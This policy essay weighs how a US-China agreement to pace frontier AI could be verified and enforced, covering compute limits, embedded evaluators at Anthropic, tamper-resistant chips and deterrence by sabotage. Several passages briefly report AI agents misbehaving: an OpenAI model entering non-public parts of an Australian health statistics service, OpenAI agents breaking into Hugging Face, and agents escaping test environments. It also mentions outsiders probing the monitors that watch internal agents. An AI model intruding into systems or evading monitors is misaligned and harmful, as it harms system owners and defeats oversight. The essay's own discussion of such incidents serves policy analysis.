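Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the draft treaty's upper limit. If better methods halved the computing power needed every year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit after two years. A smaller run also needs fewer chips and less electricity, so inspectors have less to see.

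Members could respond by lowering the agreement's limits, but the lower limits would cover many more ordinary computing projects, and members would have to agree on each change. Scher and colleagues also propose restricting research into better training methods and checking compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Enforcing such restrictions is much harder than counting chips, because a new algorithm may be a few pages of code that a dozen people understand, and governments would have to decide which research counted as dangerous. Computing limits are therefore most useful in the first years of an agreement, and less useful later unless members can also observe some of the research.

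### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them, as CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out. Outsiders who test only released models may therefore not see a model until it has helped build most of its successor.

Even a test shortly before release can be fairly limited. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 to assess how well the model could do AI research. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also edit the summary before METR approved the final text. An assessment like this can reveal a dangerous ability before the public gets the model, but not what the company has already done with the model.

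Safeguards on internal models need separate checks. METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic, and later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group. They found new vulnerabilities both times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. The exercises show that a few outsiders can find weaknesses within weeks if a company gives them access.

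### Evaluators inside the company

Before Amodei's September promise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The pilot had a one-month assessment window, whereas an embedded evaluator stays at the company.

Anthropic announced on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its risk assessments, though Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting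 firm Accenture, and is in early talks with other organizations, including Hugging Face.

Anthropic wants evaluators to be expert and independent, which means owning no shares in the company they evaluate and not depending on it. Financial independence is the easier part to arrange. METR took no payment for its work on AI research at Anthropic, but it still needs the company's permission to return.

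The bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison can see confidential records and keep most of their findings secret, but they can also order a bank to fix a problem. Other banks don't need to read the findings, because the same authorities supervise them too and can act on what was found. METR, by contrast, can't order Anthropic to do anything, and no authority supervises both American and Chinese developers.

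Access and legal power may still not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of its weaknesses but had not made the bank correct them in time. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if evaluators reported a breach and nobody had to respond by a particular date.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

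METR's study of AI research at Anthropic is the best test so far of whether outsiders can measure the pace of internal progress. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's description of the access as "unprecedented". The access included forecasts for a future model and data on each main type of training.

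METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny gives the estimates behind this conclusion, which use Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
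|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, so a system that only counted chips could have missed the change. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

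The study also shows how long it takes to detect a change of pace. METR published its estimate on November 5, 2026, about a year after the faster period began. Some of that delay was unavoidable, because one unusually good model may be luck and it takes several to establish a trend. But a developer could build two generations of models in a year, so an agreement that limited the pace of progress could not rely on benchmark trends alone. Evaluators would also need earlier signs, such as a sudden change in the share of research that AI was doing.

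### What the public version left out

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of forecasts and bottlenecks, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on withheld evidence.

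Anthropic's reason is plausible, which makes the problem harder to solve. A rival deciding whether to trust the assessment would want to see how Anthropic's methods were improving, but that information could help the rival improve its own. Without it, the rival has to trust METR's judgement. The rival might worry that METR depends on Anthropic for future access, or that a member of the team had received a job offer from the company. METR disclosed both concerns itself. The team member declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

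Even full disclosure might not have settled the matter, because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. If an agreement limited each developer to 1.5 times its earlier speed, METR's main estimate would put Anthropic in breach, but some of its alternative analyses would not. A rival that wanted to leave the agreement could cite the main estimate, and Anthropic could cite those alternatives in response. An agreement would need to set the method of measurement and a margin for error in advance.

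Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. A pacing agreement might depend on this kind of figure. A voluntary evaluator can report that a company has withdrawn a check, as METR did, but it can't force the company to allow the check.

An evaluator with access to a developer's private risk report can add precision to what the public version discloses, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one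 of the private report's indicators, and suggested that describing the result as roughly two would have been more informative than describing it as less than two.

The difference mattered because a factor of two was close to a warning threshold in Anthropic's own policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. By then, the public wording had stood for more than two months. In May, METR (2026) had already found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

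So outsiders with access challenged a company's account of itself, and the company let them publish the criticism. That should give rivals some confidence in METR. But American and Chinese developers are unlikely to accept an evaluator that only one side has chosen. Each side could nominate members of a joint team, which would see the sensitive data and publish only its findings. The team would then hold several rivals' secrets, so its own security would matter a great deal. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

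### Chips that prove or enforce compliance

Hardware could reduce the need to trust inspectors. In one proposed system, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), an extra processor monitors an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The system could prove to outsiders what the chip had been used for without revealing everything about the work, and could also block computations that broke agreed rules.

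In *Part III* of a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare two kinds of agreement that could use such chips. In a verification-based agreement, the chips only report what they have done, and members can stop complying at any time. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce rules that members can change only together.

Aarne and Petrie argue that fixed rules would probably be less stable than a verification-based agreement, even though they look safer. If a member breaks a verification-based agreement, the others can respond as soon as they find out, because their own chips aren't locked. Under fixed rules, a member that found a way around the restrictions would be free of them while its rivals' chips stayed locked, and it could refuse to approve any change that would unlock them. The first defector would therefore gain a larger lead, which makes defecting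 more tempting.

Their model has two rival powers. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, and winning a race is worth W. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and q is the first defector's chance of winning if it doesn't, neither side gains by defecting as long as:

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

With W = 1.5 and p = 10%, the agreement holds if q is below 74%. Suppose quick detection under a verification-based agreement keeps q at 60%. Defecting is then worth 0.81, and both sides stay. If fixed rules slow the other side's response and raise q to 80%, defecting is worth 1.08 and the agreement fails.

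| Value of winning (W) | Chance of catastrophe (p) | Agreement holds if the first defector's chance of winning (q) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

If the danger is above a certain cutoff, the agreement holds however likely the defector is to win. The paper puts this cutoff at p = 1/W, but its own inequality gives p = 1 − 1/W. With W = 1.5, the correct cutoff is 33% rather than 67%, so the argument for stability is stronger than the paper suggests.

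Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 68%. The two sides may also start from unequal positions. At p = 10%, a leader with an 80% chance of winning would not join without some concession, but it would join without one if it put the danger above about 17%.

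A verification-based agreement also has a serious weakness. If it collapses, every member has large numbers of unrestricted chips that it can immediately put to dangerous uses. In the model, this danger makes defection less attractive, but it also makes any collapse worse. Fixed rules would be better if a member could gain a decisive advantage within hours of defecting, before anyone could respond. In April 2025 Aarne and Petrie did not find this particularly plausible. The faster AI can improve itself, the more often negotiators should revisit that judgement.

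Fixed rules are also difficult to write, because a chip would have to identify dangerous computations from technical information alone, and the danger often depends on how someone uses the result. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which chips block a few clearly dangerous kinds of training, and developers share verifiable test results for other powerful models.

Negotiators in 2027 should not count on either kind of chip being ready. Open-source projects have already designed security processors that engineers could adapt, but rival governments would also have to trust the enclosure, the software and the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose placing international staff at every production site and testing about one in a thousand finished devices in detail. At that rate, inspectors would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices and a more than 99% chance of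 detecting a batch of 5,000.

Scher and colleagues, writing later in 2025, still expected a coalition to start with human inspectors and develop the chip mechanisms over time. When the first flexHEG chips arrived, nearly all the world's computing power would still be on chips without these mechanisms, and inspectors would have to keep monitoring the older chips until their owners replaced them.

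## What could bring China and other outsiders in?

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. Neither had offered to slow its own developers, so there was no pacing agreement for inspectors to verify. A coalition would first have to win over at least one of them, and it would achieve little without the other.

### What the two governments agreed in September

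The talks go back to a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a new round of discussions on AI safety. In Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former American officials argue that such talks give Washington a useful view of China's advances and vulnerabilities. Officials held the first dialogue in September as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Xi visited Washington a few days later, and both governments then announced two results. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, describes the American version, and Xinhua published the Chinese one:

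| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on AI |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Emergencies | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |

According to the White House, both sides agreed to use Trump's preferred name for the technology, but Chinese official reports still mostly call it AI. The difference could matter if one government thought the channel covered only the most powerful systems and the other expected to hear about any AI system.

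EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has explained publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what either side should do after an alert. It also describes how an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's personal records. If the service had been Chinese, American officials might have thought the incident too small to report, while Chinese officials might have taken it for espionage. Christopher LaRoche has warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about misreadings of this kind.

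### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had expected the dialogue there to cover ways of testing advanced models as well as the alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), is more modest. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. The account does not include the incident channel or the exchange of testing methods.

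Bessent then said the leaders had also agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the November 2024 accord described in China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), in which Joe Biden and Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. The Chinese account doesn't mention the new agreement either. Such accounts are short, so the omission doesn't prove that Bessent overstated it, but there is no public text that either side could later accuse the other of breaking. A rule about who gives military orders also doesn't limit how quickly anyone develops AI.

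It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as scheduled for that month, and neither government seems to have announced it since. Officials may have met privately, or may have counted the leaders' conversation as the round. The public can't easily check whether this deadline was met, unlike the AI companies' Paris deadline. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

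### What China has asked for

In September, Xi told Trump that China and the United States should each develop their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026). Xi wanted to continue the dialogue, prevent misuse of AI and keep humans in control of it. China has also sought a larger part in writing the rules. In 2025, Xi proposed a global AI body, according to *APEC members reached consensus on safe AI use, China's Chen Xu says* (Stan, 2026).

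None of this is an offer to slow down, and China reacted with hostility to the best-known American plan for pacing, Dario Amodei's essay of September 12. The essay also urged the US government to keep China from getting advanced chips and the machines that make them. China's commerce ministry dismissed it as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

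The distrust goes beyond this one essay. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) recounts an exchange in which the columnist told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Some Americans are just as suspicious. Before the May summit, a former arms-control official writing for the Council on Foreign Relations rated China's willingness to make and keep strong AI commitments as low.

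### China's computing gap

China's reasons to join depend partly on how much it needs from the countries that would ask it to. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took two months at Colossus 2 would take about 29 months at Horinger. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

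This comparison is between two sites, not two countries. Chinese models are also only about three to ten months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than a fourteenfold difference in computing power would suggest. Chinese developers have partly made up for the shortage with efficient methods, copying and rented chips.

Huawei's chips are also improving. In December 2026 DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. Using Huawei chips this way frees some of China's Nvidia chips for training. It doesn't show that Huawei can replace Nvidia, because answering users' questions is easier to spread across many small groups of chips than training a frontier model is. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, although as an American official defending export controls he has an incentive to think so.

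For now, China is short enough of computing power that an offer of more could matter to it. It is also close enough to the frontier that an American slowdown would soon lose most of its effect if China refused to join.

### Five kinds of proposal

| Proposal | What an outsider gains by joining | What it loses by refusing | How it could respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members control the chip supply | Chips for monitored data centers | New advanced chips | Smuggle chips or make its own |
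| Leader threatens to throttle the follower | Relief from restrictions | Speed | Restrict minerals or other exports |
| Members share supervised computing power | More computing power | The offer | Decline, or use the access to catch up |
| Rivals threaten sabotage | Safety from attack | Possibly its data centers | Hide them, defend them or retaliate |
| Members share warnings | News of dangers | Very little | Join, but report selectively |

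These proposals can be combined. The ozone treaty paired payments with a trade ban, and Scott Barrett's theory suggests that neither would have worked as well alone.

### A coalition that controls the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues built their draft treaty around the United States and China, but they argue that it would not need every country to join. If the members control the supply of advanced chips, a country that refuses to sign would still be unable to train a frontier model.

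This argument's strength depends on how many chips the outsider already has. Suppose again that a frontier run takes 5 × 10^26 operations and that each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. An outsider with 1,000 chips would need about 16 years, and one with 10,000 chips would need about 19 months. If better training methods halve the computing power required every year, then after three years the outsider with 10,000 chips could train an equally capable model in about 72 days. Control of chips therefore gives a coalition a few years to recruit or catch small outsiders.

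It works much less well against China, which has large data centers and its own chip industry. The United States, which designs the best chips, would be even harder to restrain. A treaty of this kind can do without most countries only if both China and the United States join.

Under the draft, members could also take protective action against outsiders that try anyway, starting with measures such as sanctions and extending in severe cases to sabotage or limited force. Small countries might sign partly out of fear of this, which would make the coalition larger but not more legitimate.

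### Trading throttling for pacing

If every country slows to the same speed, the country in second place stays there. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not agree to a deal that keeps it in second place permanently. The United States should therefore be ready to threaten to restrict what China needs to develop AI, and to hold off if China agrees to a shared pace. Computing power would be the obvious thing to restrict, because China has too little of it.

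Suppose that China is eight months behind, measured in months of full-speed progress, and that new restrictions would cut its speed to 75%:

| Outcome | American speed | Chinese speed | China's lag after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal, no new restrictions | 100% | 100% | 8 months |
| No deal, new restrictions | 100% | 75% | 17 months |
| Both slow equally | 50% | 50% | 8 months |
| The follower slows down later | 50% | 75% until level, then 50% | None |

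Without the threat, signing an equal deal brings China no closer to the lead and gives up its chance to overtake. The threat makes signing more attractive because refusing would set China back nine months. The United States could instead improve the offer by letting China slow down later, as in the last row, and China would then draw level after 32 months. This resembles the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a leader agrees to let its rival catch up only if the lead is small or the danger is great.

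The threat weakens as China's chip industry improves. If Chinese chips restored the country to full speed after one year, refusing would set it back three months rather than nine.

The United States may also have already weakened the threat. Nvidia's H200 is still the best chip China can buy with a licence, but according to AsiaOne, Bessent has seen a "paucity of orders" for it, so a threat to withdraw it would not hurt China much. In the same week as the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad, without publicly offering to lift the restriction in return for anything. The Montreal Protocol's trade ban was better designed, because an outsider could escape it by following the treaty's rules.

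The United States also has not always asked for something when it relaxed its controls. After Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, an article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, observed that he seemed to have received nothing from China in return. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes American policy as still undecided between bargaining with China and enforcing the controls firmly, and expects something in between. Trading throttling for pacing would require bargaining and firm enforcement, since the controls must be strict enough to hurt China and the president must be willing to lift them if China agrees.

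China could answer with threats of its own. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* describes an American administration trying to secure Chinese minerals and magnets and to end a boycott of American soybeans. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip, Rhodium Group took the decision as an implicit admission that China's leverage worked. Barrett and Dannenberg's objection to tariffs applies here, because a country already under restrictions has little reason not to retaliate.

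### Does pressure speed up self-sufficiency?

Chip restrictions may also encourage China to build its own chip industry, which would make the restrictions useless. If Chinese companies can't count on getting American chips, more of them will buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on making better chips.

The Carnegie article replies that China's drive for its own chip industry long predates the American restrictions, and that Beijing had already signalled it would make customers keep using Huawei products. Later events partly support this. China limited imports of the H200 even after the United States approved them, so removing the restrictions did not bring the customers back. But by then China had lived with American controls for three years, which may have convinced its government that foreign supplies were unreliable. The controls may well have sped up China's effort, though they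 probably didn't start it.

AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* proposes a compromise in which the United States would peg the quality of its exported chips to that of China's own, so that the American advantage stays fixed. Chinese companies would still have a reason to buy American chips, and Huawei would have a harder time replacing Nvidia. But Salib and Goldstein think China will refuse a fixed American advantage, and the peg would create one in hardware. The United States wouldn't need China's consent to sell chips this way, but if the peg were part of a pacing deal, it would have to offer China a prospect of closing the gap.

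### Is pacing containment by another name?

Some Chinese critics think pacing is aimed at their country. In the state-run Global Times, Qi's (2026) *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* reports that Chinese experts see little difference between Americans who want to slow down and those who reject a moratorium, because they think both groups want to contain China and preserve American dominance.

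They are wrong about the direct effect of a slowdown, because a limit on American developers would help Chinese ones catch up. House Speaker Mike Johnson, quoted in the same article, opposes a moratorium for that reason. Someone who only wanted to contain China would not slow American companies down.

But the critics have a better case against combining a slowdown with tighter chip controls, as Amodei proposed in his first essay. The controls would protect the American lead while the companies slowed down. A Chinese official could fairly ask whether the United States would continue the slowdown once its lead was gone. Amodei's own warning that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead suggests that it would not.

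Negotiators could answer much of this objection by putting chip controls and speed limits in the same agreement. The controls would ease in stages as inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to the limits, and would return if it stopped. The United States would have to give something up in return for China's compliance. It would also have to trust inspectors to detect a breach before the extra chips made cheating more rewarding.

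### Computing power under supervision

A coalition could also rent computing power to outsiders, such as China or smaller countries. The chips would be in data centers where inspectors could see how they were used, and the coalition could cut off a renter that broke the agreed limits.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar offer. Countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with civilian nuclear power if they accept inspections. The main danger is that the recipient diverts the help to weapons. In the best-known case, India, which was outside the treaty, used a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. Rented computing power is safer in one respect, because the coalition keeps the hardware and can switch it off. But the coalition can't take back a model that the renter has already trained and copied.

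China has good reasons to be wary of such an offer. Foreign inspectors might learn how its developers work, and a political dispute could end the supply overnight. The November rule on renting chips abroad has probably strengthened the fear of losing supply. The rule was written to keep Chinese companies away from advanced chips, but it works through licences, which American officials could grant to data centers that accept inspection. Chinese companies could then use advanced chips on agreed terms.

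Supervised access would appeal more to countries that have few chips and no frontier developer, because they would gain a lot from it and have few secrets for inspectors to discover.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a much harsher inducement. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the project with anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and this threat deters each side from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

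The threat of sabotage can work without a signed agreement. It also gives the country that is behind some power over the leader. China can't cut the United States off from advanced chips, but it might be able to damage an American data center.

Whether the threat of sabotage deters a government depends on how likely the sabotage is to succeed. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 10 to a government and a sabotaged one is worth -5. If its rival has a 50% chance of noticing in time and a 60% chance of stopping the project once it acts, the bid succeeds 70% of the time and is worth 5.5 on average, so the government goes ahead. If both chances are 90%, the bid succeeds only 19% of the time and is worth -2.15 on average, so the government holds back.

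Noticing an acceleration in time may be the harder part. Even with inside access, METR reported Anthropic's acceleration about a year after it began. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information, and might wait too long or attack a project that was no threat.

An attack could also start a wider conflict, since a country that loses a data center may retaliate against other kinds of targets. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to reduce this danger by making clear in advance which actions would bring which response, and by building data centers far from cities. They can also reply that rivals can sabotage each other whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine of sabotage.

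That is true, but a declared policy of sabotage would make accidents more dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without instructions from any government. If agents did the same to a Chinese developer while the United States was openly threatening sabotage, China could easily conclude that the attack was deliberate. Governments that relied on this kind of deterrence would need a working incident channel more than any others would.

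### Warnings without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, has proposed a pact in which rivals share warning signs without having to trust one another. The incident channel between the US and China could become a simple version of such a pact.

A pact of this kind can work without trust partly because recipients can check some warnings themselves. If an American developer reports that its agents learned to escape a common type of test environment, a Chinese developer can test whether its own agents do the same. A government gains by joining because its developers learn about dangers before they encounter them. The two sides could begin as Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests in the EconoTimes article, by exchanging limited technical information without sensitive details.

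The weakness is that an outsider loses almost nothing by refusing to join, and a member can join and then keep quiet about embarrassing incidents. One possible remedy comes from Wagman's former field. The Financial Action Task Force, to which both the United States and China belong, publishes a list of countries with weak controls on money laundering, and banks become more careful about doing business there. Insurers and cloud companies might react in the same way to a list of countries that fail to report AI incidents.

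Governments that reject pacing can still agree to this kind of cooperation, partly because it need not slow anyone down. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress hoped the two sides would discuss pacing, but also suggested that they define urgent safety concerns together and share research. Better tests and safeguards make AI safer at any speed, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model they also raise the speed at which developers can safely advance.

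This approach has limits, though. In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the incident channel a good first step but points out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. Abiri wants the two countries to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Better safeguards can also encourage developers to speed up, as in Gan's model. If the main danger is that AI advances faster than anyone can make it safe, warnings and shared tests are not a substitute for a limit. They could still prepare the two governments for one, since years of comparing test results would make it easier to agree on how to measure progress.

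### The United States as the outsider

Most of these proposals assume that the United States leads the coalition and China has to be persuaded. But in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI while Xi called for safety coordination, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). If other countries negotiated a pacing agreement in 2027, the United States could well refuse to join.

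An agreement without the United States would be in serious trouble, because it has the leading developers and the most computing power to offer. Supervised access to other countries' chips would hardly tempt it. Its allies control parts of the supply chain and could, in principle, restrict American companies. The Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and South Korea makes much of their memory. But these allies rely on the United States for their security, and it would take an extraordinary change in relations for them to try. China could apply pressure without their help, by withholding minerals and magnets or by threatening sabotage. Its trade leverage may already have helped to loosen American chip controls, but slowing AI development would be a much larger concession, and sabotage could start a wider conflict.

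Persuasion is therefore more promising than pressure. The heads of several American AI companies already want common limits, and a rule that also bound China would address the administration's main objection, that slowing down would hand China the lead. Trump's dislike of global regulation may not extend to a deal between two countries. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026).

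China might not join a pacing agreement without the United States either. Xi can call for human control and coordination without China giving up anything, as long as Washington rejects the rules that might follow. An American offer of equal limits would test how much China is prepared to accept.

### What middle powers can do

Countries with no frontier developer can still determine how well an agreement works. Malaysia and Singapore, for example, host data centers that a company restrained elsewhere could use. These countries would probably join a coalition that offered them reliable access to chips, and might host unrestrained work if it didn't. Another Carnegie Endowment article (May 2025) recommended using American chips as leverage and treating partners such as India, Israel and Poland more generously. But a government that signs only to get chips may not work very hard to catch smugglers.

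Middle powers also have expertise to offer. British government testers helped examine China's Kimi K3 within days of its announcement, and neutral countries could supply inspectors or host the joint team that would hold both rivals' secrets. They would have more influence if they agreed on terms among themselves first. At APEC, the senior Chinese official Chen Xu announced that members had reached an important consensus on AI but gave no details, so other countries can't yet build on it. A group of middle powers could publish a definition of a serious AI incident, with a reporting deadline, and begin following it themselves. The United States and China could then adopt a definition that neither had written.
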